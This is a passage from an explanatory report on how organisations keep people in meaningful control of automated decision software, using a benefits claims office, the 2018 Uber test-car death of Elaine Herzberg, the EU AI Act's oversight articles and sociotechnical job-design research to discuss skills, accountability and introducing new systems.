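The office could use live claims instead. Each month, each of the 200 caseworkers would decide two randomly chosen claims before seeing the software's answer, for a total of 400 claims. A senior caseworker would settle any disagreement before the office sent the decision. At half an hour per claim, this would take 200 hours, but it could replace the 100-hour random check of claims that nobody would otherwise review. It would also be a better check, because caseworkers who decide first cannot simply agree with the software.

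Having people decide before they see the AI's opinion may do little for immediate accuracy. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors using AI outperformed those using conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. The stronger reason for having people decide first is to keep them in practice, which a short trial is not designed to measure.

Rotating people between tasks helps reduce boredom. An office can limit each person's time on flagged claims to about an hour, then move them to telephone calls. This is easy where each file contains everything the next person needs. In a chemical plant, however, each change of operator loses some of the last operator's understanding of what the process is doing, so frequent rotation could make supervision worse.

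Caseworkers can also keep some whole tasks, handling certain claims from application to payment with the software as an assistant. This gives them practice during their ordinary work and lets them see the results of their decisions. However, the work is slower, and there are more errors if the software is better at those claims. Claims from self-employed people, whose incomes are irregular, would be a sensible choice. For aircraft cockpits, researchers have proposed dynamic allocation, which they call *adaptive automation*. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe it in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* as an attempt to keep the benefits of automation while limiting its drawbacks.

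All these methods preserve skills that people already have. The Polish doctors had learned their work without AI, but a new caseworker may never have decided a claim alone. That caseworker should probably work unassisted for the first few months, with a colleague checking the results. To test these methods, the office could give everyone the same ten closed claims to decide without the software twice a year, and compare the scores of teams that practise in different ways.

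### What makes the job worth doing

Even a well-practised supervisor may have a bad job. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She described operators who have lost the skill to take over as having a job that is both very boring and very responsible.

Fred Emery listed six requirements people have of the work itself. Trist distinguishes these from the conditions trade unions had fought for, such as fair pay, job security and safety, which remain necessary. The same six requirements make up Cherns's principle of design and human values. A 1976 Norwegian law gave workers the right to demand jobs that met them.

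| Emery's requirement | What it might mean for a caseworker who supervises software |
|---|---|
| Reasonable demands and some variety | A mix of claims, and work besides pressing "approve" |
| Continued learning on the job | Results of appeals, and time to discuss them |
| An area of decision-making of one's own | The power to change the software's proposal without asking |
| Social support and recognition | Colleagues to consult, and credit for errors caught |
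| A meaningful connection between the work and life outside it | Seeing that a family kept its home |
| A desirable future, not necessarily promotion | Skills that will still be useful when the software changes |

Managers cannot find out whether a job meets these requirements just by asking whether people are satisfied. Trist points out that people who expect no job to teach them anything soon stop wanting to learn. People may also not know how they feel about a redesigned job until they have done it. Not everyone wants more responsibility, and Trist suggests that a work group can make room for such differences more easily than a row of identical jobs can. He also recommends linking jobs where a single one is stressful or makes no visible contribution to the product. Reviewing flagged claims all day might well have both problems, which is a reason to share it among the whole team.

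Sharon Parker and Gudela Grote updated this tradition in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* (2022). They argued that digital technology can improve or damage features of work such as autonomy, feedback and the use of skill, depending on how people design and use it. For example, the same claims software could show caseworkers how their past decisions turned out or report their speed to a manager every hour, and it could leave them the interesting decisions or only the typing. *Data-driven information for action* likewise calls a good work system a "design choice", and warns that the prospect of quick profit tempts organisations to take shortcuts.

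### When a good job and good supervision conflict

Good jobs and good supervision need many of the same things. Results of appeals help people learn and recognise the software's mistakes. Variety keeps people interested and in practice. A preliminary study that Bainbridge cites found that operators had less stress and better health where they received coherent information and the process was easy to control. This correlation could reflect other differences between the plants, but it gives a manager who cares only about errors a reason to care about job quality, especially since stress leads to errors.

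The two aims can still conflict. Emery's requirements favour a varied job, but the people in the 1993 experiment noticed failures best when monitoring was all they did. The office could set aside an hour without telephone calls for reviewing claims, and vary the work during the rest of the day. This would help people concentrate, but give them less freedom to decide when to do each task.

Social support can also weaken a check. Two caseworkers who discuss a claim before deciding it will learn from each other and probably enjoy the work more. But if one talks the other into a mistake, the office has lost its second opinion. They should decide separately, then talk. The KOMPASS criterion of task completeness has a similar drawback. Handling a claim from application to payment is satisfying, but it would let the same person do the work and check it, and people easily overlook their own mistakes.

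Planting errors is more awkward. The office could insert false claims so that supervisors meet a fault every day, which might keep them alert. But Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the computer's failures would make operators distrust it, and caseworkers might feel that their employer was trying to catch them out. The office could reduce both problems by announcing the practice, revealing each planted claim as soon as somebody has decided it, and keeping the results out of performance reviews, though some people would still dislike the practice.

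Convenience can also hinder learning. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a process from a display so clear that they never had to think about it. A caseworker who always receives a neat summary of a tenant's income may decide faster but never learn to read accounts. The summary suits urgent claims, but the practice claims could come with only the original documents.

A further difficulty is that some people prefer routine work. The clerks at Rolls-Royce who asked for routine work could have it because somebody else handled the difficult invoices. An office can offer similar work to caseworkers who do not want to keep up the full range of skills, but it should not then count them among the people who can correct the software. Their colleagues then have to do more of the reviewing and may reasonably expect more pay.

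Sometimes no rearrangement of tasks will produce a decent job. If software makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions on simple claims, a person who watches all of them will see almost nothing but correct ones. Pleasant surroundings and a friendly supervisor will not change that. The office would do better to let the software decide these claims without anyone watching, and have people examine samples and appeals.

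## Matching authority and responsibility to control

If the claims office lets software decide simple claims with nobody watching, somebody still has to answer for the ones it gets wrong. Organisations often pick whoever works nearest to the software, even if that person can do little about its mistakes. Designers can spot this problem more easily if they separate four things that people tend to run together:

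- *Control* is the actual ability to influence an outcome. An engineer who can change the software's confidence threshold controls how many claims people review, with or without permission.
- *Authority* is the recognised right to make a decision or command a resource. A team leader may have the authority to approve an emergency payment.
- *Responsibility* is the duty to make something happen or to prevent it. Intake staff have a responsibility to ask for missing documents.
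- *Accountability* means having to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences. The head of the office may have to explain a wrongful refusal in public, and could lose the job over it.

### A check for mismatches

Under Cherns's principle of power and authority, people who need equipment, materials or other resources to meet their responsibilities should have access to them and the authority to command them. In return, they accept responsibility for using them prudently and economically. For someone who supervises software, the scarcest resources are usually time and information.

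A designer can check a system against this principle by listing, for each important outcome, who can influence it, who may decide, who must act and who answers for the result. The designer then looks for names that appear in one list but not another.

Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study vehicles in which a person shares control with automation, proposed a similar scheme in 2012. Ability makes control possible, authority permits it, and responsibility motivates it. They argue that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

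responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A reviewer who has a duty to prevent wrong refusals needs the authority to overturn them without a manager's signature and the ability to open the payslips.

The American researcher David Woods had already described people in this position in the 1980s, when he wrote about expert systems, programs that worked out a solution and presented it for a person to accept or reject. The person remained responsible for the outcome but had little effective authority, because the program did the reasoning and gave them no good way to judge the answer.

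The formula does not catch every mismatch. A software vendor with a great deal of ability and no responsibility satisfies it perfectly. The check does catch this case, because it also asks who answers. In the claims office, it might give these results:

| Outcome | Who can influence it | Who may decide | Who must act | Who answers | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision on one of the 2,000 uncertain claims | The reviewer | The reviewer | The reviewer | The reviewer | None, if the reviewer has enough time and can see the documents |
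| Wrong decision on one of the 8,000 claims that nobody reviews | The manager who chose which claims to review, and the developer | The manager | Nobody | The caseworker whose name is on the letter | The caseworker answers for a decision that the manager left to the software |
| A new version of the software misreads payslips | The developer | The developer | The analyst, who reports the fault | The office | The developer has control but does not answer for the harm |
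| A tenant loses a home while waiting for money | The team, but only with a signature | A senior manager, who signs urgent payments | The team | The team | The team has the duty without the authority |

Each mismatch has a possible remedy. The office could let teams make urgent payments up to a fixed limit without a signature. It could require the vendor, by contract, to pay for reopening claims spoiled by a faulty update. It could also put the manager's name on decisions nobody reviews.

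The office could instead make the reviewers answerable for all 10,000 claims. Their 500 hours a month allow 15 minutes for each of the 2,000 uncertain claims, but only 3 minutes per claim if they review all 10,000, barely enough to open the file and compare a figure or two. Although a named person would be responsible for every decision, the reviewers would have to approve most claims almost unread and answer for errors they had no time to find.

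It is fairer to hold the reviewers accountable for the uncertain claims and the manager accountable for choosing which claims not to send them. The manager cannot prevent every error among the 8,000 either, so it would be unreasonable to blame the manager for each one. But the manager can have someone check a random sample every month and can send more claims to reviewers if the error rate rises, and should be accountable for doing both.

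### What being in control requires

The hardest part of the check is deciding who can influence an outcome, because people often look more in control than they are. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that writers who warn of losing control to AI seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they list four things it requires. Each suggests a question about the reviewers:

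| Requirement | Question about the reviewers |
|---|---|
| Setting goals, and changing them when necessary | Can they decide to slow down when a batch of claims looks doubtful? |
| A working control loop, made up of sensing, deciding and intervening | Can they see the documents, think about them and change the decision before the letter goes out? |
| Requisite variety, meaning enough possible responses | Can they ask for a missing letter, or only press "approve" or "refuse"? |
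| Goals that agree with one another | Does their pay depend on speed while the office asks them for accuracy? |

Control can fail at any of these points. For example, if appeal results take six months to arrive, the reviewers' sensing is too slow, however much freedom they have to act.

Most of the literature on losing control concerns control of the AI itself. Chin and colleagues focus more on whether people can still get what they want, and they observe that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after an excellent harvest. An office that can switch off its software at any time controls the software, but if none of its staff can still decide a claim by hand, it does not control payments to its tenants, because switching off the software would stop the payments.

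This definition is too strict for deciding who is accountable for what. A lifeguard cannot reliably prevent every drowning but can fairly be blamed for not watching the pool. A person can usually be held accountable if they had a real chance to affect the outcome.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and a single employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

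The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
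| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back its braking for one second |
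| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's previous locations, so it could not determine that Herzberg was crossing the road. Its designers also had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for these pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

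Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The company relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. By the time the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe, not prevent it.

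Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, which made the results look better. But when a British research centre restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

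Vasquez's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

Until about five months earlier, Uber had sent its test cars out with two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The company had no dedicated safety manager and rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so it knew that some were not watching the road.

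Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, on a short loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. By then it had put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking switched on. Uber made these changes within nine months, which suggests it could have done much of this before the crash.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency's findings do not assign blame or legal liability.

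The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the question of charges to Polk, another county's attorney. Polk (2019) found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and gave no further reasons (Jones Day, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (Houck, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*).

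The case ended in July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports the arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television show played on another phone on the passenger seat. It also said Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone.

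### Moral crumple zones

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies this idea to how people may wrongly hold someone responsible for an action when that person had limited control over an automated system. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

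John Naughton, a columnist for the British newspaper *The Observer*, applied the term in Memex's *Moral crumple zones* to the Uber operator, the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France Flight 447. The airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the automation handed control to the crew, who tried to fly it but could not understand what was happening. Vasquez, by contrast, was looking elsewhere during the two to four seconds in which an attentive person could probably have saved Herzberg's life.

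Vasquez had limited control, but it covered the one thing the prosecution blamed her for. A defender of Elish could reply that decades of experiments have shown that people are bad at watching reliable automation for long periods, and that Uber had given Vasquez a task at which many people would fail. This is a good reason for leniency and for blaming whoever designed the job. It is a weaker excuse for streaming a television show, which Vasquez could have chosen not to do.

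Elish's idea fits the treatment of the company better. Uber controlled the delay, the disabled brakes, the number of people in the car and the checking of the cameras, but prosecutors charged only the person in the driving seat. Uber did pay a settlement, close its testing in Arizona and receive severe criticism from federal investigators. The term "misattribution" suggests that blame went to the wrong person, but the person in the driving seat deserved some of it. The greater problem in Tempe was that criminal blame did not extend to Uber as well.

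However blame is divided, an organisation that relies solely on one person's attention to deal with a dangerous failure should find out beforehand how often people in that position pay attention. Uber could have done so by watching its own recordings.

### Whether anyone is to blame when a machine learns

In Tempe, people had deliberately chosen most of the settings that mattered. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a harder case in a 2004 paper and called it the *responsibility gap*. We can justly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning cannot always predict what it will do, even in principle, so it might cause harm for which nobody is justly to blame.

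One reply is that somebody always chose to deploy the machine. That person can be at fault without predicting what it will do, just as someone who lets a tiger loose in a park is at fault without knowing whom it will bite. The American philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because it would result from human decisions about how to develop a technology and whom to hold responsible for it.

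This reply works well for risks that the owner knew about or should have known about. In those cases the owner is to blame for taking the risk, which may be a lesser fault than causing the injury on purpose. The reply is less convincing when a careful organisation has thoroughly tested a useful system and something unforeseeable happens. There may then be nobody to blame, as when a well-maintained bridge fails in an unprecedented storm. The victims still need compensation, and the law can require a manufacturer to pay it without proof that anyone was at fault. Matthias's gap is therefore a gap in blame, and it need not leave victims without a remedy.

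Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took another approach in 2018, asking what would give people *meaningful human control* over an autonomous system. The phrase came from debates about weapons. They proposed two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may justly hold that person responsible for its effects.

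Under these conditions, having a person at the wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. Uber's system failed at tracking because it could not respond properly to a strong reason to slow down, a woman walking into the road. Its designers had made no provision for people crossing where she did. In the claims office, software fails in the same way if it refuses a claim because a letter is one day late, even though the claimant has been in hospital.

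Tracing is easier to fake because it concerns what a person understands. An office could appear to satisfy it by appointing a well-informed official who signs for the software but has no power to change it. That official would be a crumple zone. An office that uses the tracing condition should therefore also check the official's authority, including whether he or she can suspend the software.

### A theory for systems that keep changing

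Gudela Grote, one of the researchers behind KOMPASS, later wrote about the relationship between firms that develop AI and firms that use it. In *Taming artificial intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue that AI becomes less risky when the people who control it are also accountable for it.

They define control as understanding what is happening and being able to influence it in predictable ways. Their definition of accountability comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An accountable person has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as an employer, a regulator or a court, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Control enables people to prevent harm, and accountability motivates them to do it. Someone who is accountable without control therefore lacks the means to prevent harm, while someone who has control without accountability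 may have no reason to prevent it beyond self-interest. These two faults often occur together, because a person in control can pass the accountability to somebody who has no control.

According to earlier research that Grote and colleagues cite, people find it less stressful to answer for their work when they have more freedom in how they do it, and accountability reduces biases in judgement only among people who understand those biases.

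Machine learning complicates the picture in two ways. Developers themselves may be unable to predict a system that keeps adapting. And if the system learns from its use, developers and users both shape it, which makes it hard to say who controls what. Grote and colleagues therefore want organisations to decide how adaptable a system should be at the same time as they decide who will answer for it. They distinguish three levels:

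| | Low adaptability | Medium adaptability | High adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A programmed system, or a trained one with few parameters | A trained system with many parameters, frozen before use | A deep neural network that continuously learns from new data |
| Who controls the outcomes | Users, if the system is explainable and leaves the final decision to them | Users partly at best, and developers partly, by setting limits on its use | Developers partly, through intense testing and monitoring; users not at all |
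| Who answers for the outcomes | Users | Developers | Developers |
| Who answers for how the system functions | Developers | Developers | Developers, or their senior managers if the developers cannot have enough control |
| What senior managers answer for | Giving users and developers the power to act | Supporting developers, and preventing users from abusing the control they have left | Monitoring and feedback, so that both organisations keep learning |

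Every entry that makes users or developers responsible for something applies only if somebody has first given them the means to control it. For a highly adaptive system, those means might include an *operating envelope*, a set of limits within which the system may act. For example, developers who trained a face recognition system only on well-lit photographs could prevent it from making decisions about dark ones.

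Developers can also choose a less adaptable system because they will have to answer for what it does. Grote and colleagues describe teams that built chatbots for an Amazon competition. The chatbots had to be engaging and stay within socially acceptable limits. Most teams relied on scripted rules, which gave them more control over what the chatbots said than large language models would have. In another case, researchers and a public health agency were developing a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool. After long consultation, they chose a model that everyone involved could understand over more complex ones that were slightly more accurate.

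The rest of the theory concerns how organisations reach such agreements. Grote and colleagues favour *decentralised governance*, in which everyone closely involved agrees on the rules, rather than one powerful firm setting them. They also favour *integrative negotiation*, in which the parties look for shared gains. If each side treats the negotiation as a contest, it will try to keep as much control and accept as little accountability as possible. A developer might instead recognise that a more transparent system leads to fewer mistakes by users, and so to fewer claims against the developer. Grote and colleagues expect such agreements to be more likely if the parties share information freely and try to understand each other's perspectives. Where one side is much stronger, they also hope that a shared norm that everyone is accountable for reducing risk will help.

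They give the example of a company that was developing a tool to help with hiring. Its data scientists wanted performance assessments of existing staff, and employees and managers were being asked to hand them over. The personnel department explained the legal and ethical limits to the data scientists, tried to persuade managers and employees that the tool would lead to better decisions, and set up a new company-wide standard for the assessments.

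Nobody has yet tested these six linked propositions as a theory. The examples make them plausible, but Grote and colleagues chose those examples to illustrate the argument. They acknowledge that they assumed a simple case of one company developing technology for others, left out market and legal pressures, and considered only indirectly the people whom AI decisions affect. A tenant whose claim is refused, for example, therefore has no part in the negotiations.

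A more basic worry is that a firm could avoid accountability by giving up control. If developers answer only for what they can control, releasing a system that nobody understands looks like a good defence. Under the theory, accountability then passes to the developers' senior managers, who usually understand the system even less but do control whether to release it. The case for holding them accountable therefore depends on the argument that somebody chose to deploy the system. That seems right, but it means that the people who answer for the riskiest systems will have much less than full control over them.

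The organisation that buys the system should answer for more than monitoring and feedback, because it has a lot of control over the consequences. It is reasonable not to hold caseworkers responsible for the output of software they cannot understand or influence, but their employer chose to buy it and could decide never to use it on claims where a refusal might lead to eviction.

Powerful firms may also refuse to explain how their systems work. Grote and colleagues describe how Uber refused to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers, and how Tesla resisted an American regulator that wanted to know exactly how its Autopilot worked. They think such firms may cooperate once it is clear to the firms that openness reduces the risk of legal claims and damage to their reputation. This is more likely where victims know that the system has harmed them. The family of someone killed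 by a car can sue, but a tenant may never find out that software misread a payslip. A small benefits office also has little to offer a large vendor in return for openness.

The three levels also combine two different properties: whether a system adapts and how easy it is to understand. Freezing a large neural network stops it from adapting but does not make it easier to understand. Many current AI products use a model that stays fixed until the developer replaces it, so for the claims office, the software changes only on dates the vendor chooses. This is easier to manage than continuous learning because the office can test each new version before using it. It also makes clear who should answer for a change.

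The theory is most useful to the office for deciding what to negotiate in its contract with the vendor. The vendor could be responsible for the accuracy of each version on an agreed range of documents, such as typed payslips in the national language. The office could be responsible for keeping other documents out of the software and for giving its reviewers enough time. Each could keep records of errors that the other can inspect. Grote and colleagues hope that accountability can be shared without becoming so diffuse that nobody feels it, and putting these responsibilities in writing is one way to keep them from becoming too diffuse.

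### Legal duties of human oversight

When negotiation between unequal parties fails, the law can impose duties on both. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does this for uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, including software that helps public authorities judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, so the Act would cover the claims office if it were in the EU.

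Article 14 concerns the design of the system. The provider, usually the company that developed it, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
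- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely

Article 26 concerns the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the *deployer*. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

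The two articles resemble the scheme of Flemisch and colleagues, because Article 14 mostly concerns ability and Article 26 adds authority. They place the legal duties on organisations, so they give an employer no reason to make a reviewer personally answerable for whatever the software does. But neither article specifies how much time an overseer must have. An office that allowed 3 minutes a claim could argue that it had appointed trained people with full power to override the software. A regulator could reply that nobody can interpret the output correctly in 3 minutes, and that "support" includes time. Nobody can be sure which argument would succeed until regulators or courts have dealt with such cases.

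The duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Steptoe explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. The duties will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms, and to AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

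Until then, a benefits office in the EU has to comply with data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German company could be making an automated decision just by producing a credit score, if the lender drew strongly on that score. Adding a person who nearly always follows the software may therefore not be enough to avoid the restriction.

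### Evidence on whether oversight duties work

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green compared 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the overseeing that the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies did harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. He did not measure what happened in agencies before and after they adopted a policy, so his study gives good reason to doubt such policies but doesn't show how much difference any of them made.

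From 2014, Poland's job centres, which are much like the office in this report's running case, used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the category, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The reasons they gave included lack of time and fear of trouble with their supervisors. Neither reason concerns the software's accuracy, and both suggest that the clerks had little practical ability to use their authority. The low rate of changes alone would not show this, because the software could have been nearly always right.

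Experiments suggest that accountability can reduce errors when people have the means to check the automation. In 2000 Skitka and colleagues repeated their flight simulator task and found that students who had to justify their accuracy or overall performance followed the computer's mistakes less often than students who did not. The students could always check reliable gauges, so accountability gave them a reason to use control they already had. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, telling them that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, made fewer such errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

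Green proposed that an agency should have to show that its planned oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. The claims office could test this cheaply with closed claims that contain known errors. It would give reviewers the same screen, powers and time as in ordinary work, and count how many errors they found and how many correct decisions they wrongly changed. If reviewers found most of the errors in 15 minutes and hardly any in 3, the office would know how many claims it could fairly hold them responsible for.

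## Introducing the system and revising it

Once the claims office has decided who reviews which claims and who is responsible for them, it still has to move 200 caseworkers to the new system while 10,000 claims a month keep arriving. The office should put somebody in charge of each of three tasks, which come from Cherns's principles: running the work during the change (transitional organisation), making sure pay, training, promotion and measurement support what the design needs (support congruence), and revising the system later (incompletion).

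### Running the work during the change

People get less of their ordinary work done while they are learning a new system. Suppose training and trial runs take 10 per cent of every caseworker's time for three months. The office then decides 9,000 of the 10,000 claims it receives each month and ends up with 3,000 people waiting. Even if it could decide 10,500 a month afterwards, clearing the backlog would take another six months.

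Alternatively, the office could move one of its ten districts to the new system each month. If the district's 20 caseworkers spend 30 per cent of that month on the change, they leave 300 claims unprocessed, which the other 180 caseworkers can cover by taking fewer than two extra claims each. But the office has to run both systems for ten months. The design team could support the district that is changing, while the existing managers remain responsible for paying claimants in every district.

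Introducing a system in stages can also divide the staff. Trist describes an American coal mine that tried a self-regulating section in the 1970s, with good results for productivity and safety. When the mine started a second section, some experienced men withdrew their bids at the last moment to stay with their foreman. Inexperienced recruits took their places and earned the top rate of pay. Nobody had broken the seniority rules, but the resentment split the union, and the mine never managed to extend the arrangement to everyone. The claims office could reduce this risk by publishing the order of the districts in advance and paying staff in the first district no more than staff in the last.

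Staff also need to know whether they will keep their jobs. Mumford reports that in Denmark in the 1970s, it was extremely difficult to change the organisation of work while firms were laying people off. At Bolsover colliery in 1953, a new method of mining with self-regulating groups would remove 600 of 1,800 jobs. Managers put the decision to a meeting of the entire colliery. The union and management jointly interviewed every man and arranged transfers, with housing, or help finding other work for those who would leave.

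Middle managers may have the most to lose. When the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro tried to spread sociotechnical changes through the whole firm, about 500 middle managers refused. Trist thought that more help earlier might have persuaded them. But if a design removes a manager's job, the manager is right to see it as a threat, and a different job would help. In the claims office, team leaders who used to hand out claims could take over dealings with the vendor and the appeals team.

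The transition usually lasts longer than the installation. O'Reilly's *Navigate the Transition* describes a chief executive who spent nearly one full staff meeting a month on a reorganisation for a year after people had moved into their new roles, and kept it on every agenda for a second year.

### Pay and the East Midlands mines

A project in the East Midlands coalfield failed even though it prepared people unusually well. The area manager, W. V. Sheppard, had developed a method of continuous mining in which groups of 20 to 25 men carried out every operation on a single shift. All the men could do several jobs and earned the same daily wage. Trist reports that productivity and satisfaction were consistently high, and Sheppard's area began to spread the method to six pits. Each pit sent a group of eight operators, foremen and mechanics to a training school for a week, which included a visit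 to the original mine. The groups then started meeting weekly to compare experiences.

The research ended when a new chairman took over the division. Management now saw the project only as a trial of Sheppard's cutting machine, and thought a rival machine had better prospects. The union negotiated special pay for operators of new equipment, which divided the groups, and separate bonuses for other classes of worker divided them further. Within a year or two the old organisation had returned.

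Under the equal wage, a man could leave the machine to help elsewhere without losing pay, whereas special pay gave operators a reason to guard their places on it. Pay was probably not the only cause, because the groups had lost their senior support at about the same time. Trist, who drew on psychoanalysis, also suspected unconscious envy of the innovators. A simpler explanation is that the chairman of a divisional board had an obvious reason to dislike the project, because the researchers' own study of the area had concluded that such boards seemed unnecessary. Trist offers no evidence that this affected the decision.

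The Danish projects also found that group working needs a wage system that reinforces it. *Organization Design* (1996), following the management scholar Jay Galbraith, makes the broader point that an organisation developing a new capability needs structures, rewards and personnel practices that are consistent with one another.

The claims office can look for conflicts by asking what a sensible person would do under its present rules. A reviewer who earns a bonus for each claim makes three times as much in bonuses per hour by spending 5 minutes on each one instead of 15. If promotion goes to whoever closes the most claims, reviewers who take time to teach a colleague hurt their own chances. If training covers only the software, people will forget how to decide claims without it. And if managers rank teams by how many errors each team reports, teams will report fewer.

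Reviewing doubtful claims is harder than routine work, so the office does not have to pay everyone the same. Several new factories of the late 1960s paid people for what they knew, whatever task they were doing that day. The office could likewise pay more to every caseworker who qualifies as a reviewer. Anyone could earn the higher rate by learning to review claims, and would keep it when helping with the post.

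### Ninety work teams and the signs of decline

A design may not last even if it produces good results. Researchers at Trist's centre at the University of Pennsylvania studied a very large organisation in which 90 work teams had existed at some time over ten years, and only two were left. One main reason was layoffs in the recession of the mid-1970s, which had broken up some of the teams. Another was weak support in the wider organisation. When the person who had started a team left, the team faded out, however well it had done economically.

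Some of the 90 might have ended anyway, because organisations reorganise ordinary departments too, and Trist gives no figure for those. But a team that depends on one manager's protection will probably not survive that manager's departure. The office should therefore write the design into things that stay in place when managers change, such as job descriptions, the pay agreement and the training budget.

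These cases suggest some signs that a design is coming undone:

- One task within a group acquires its own pay rate or grade.
- Senior managers discuss the equipment and no longer mention how people work with it.
- Only one person can explain why the groups exist.
- New managers arrive without learning how the groups work, as happened in the weaving sheds at Ahmedabad in India.
- Growth brings back narrow jobs. In a British retail chain, four to six people had shared all the tasks in each small shop, but when the firm enlarged its shops, specialised jobs with different statuses appeared.
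- Supervisors start allocating tasks inside the group again.

Any of these changes might be a sensible revision. A larger shop may need a specialist butcher, for example. A change is worrying when nobody compared it with the original design before making it.

### Who may redesign the system

The principle of incompletion allows people to revise a design, and the office has to decide who may do so. According to STS Roundtable, one reason to leave a design open is to meet the needs of future job-holders, who cannot take part in the original design because they have not been hired yet.

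A good way to choose who should decide on a change is to look at whom it affects. A team can change its own rota or the order in which it handles claims with only its own experience as evidence. Changes to how the software treats all payslips go to the group of caseworkers and analysts that tests such corrections. The head of the office should decide on any change to the standard of proof, after hearing from the teams and the tenants' advice service.

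Software complicates this because the vendor can redesign part of the system without asking anyone. A more accurate new version can still make the office's decisions worse. The current version makes 300 errors a month, and careful review of the uncertain claims cuts them to 160.

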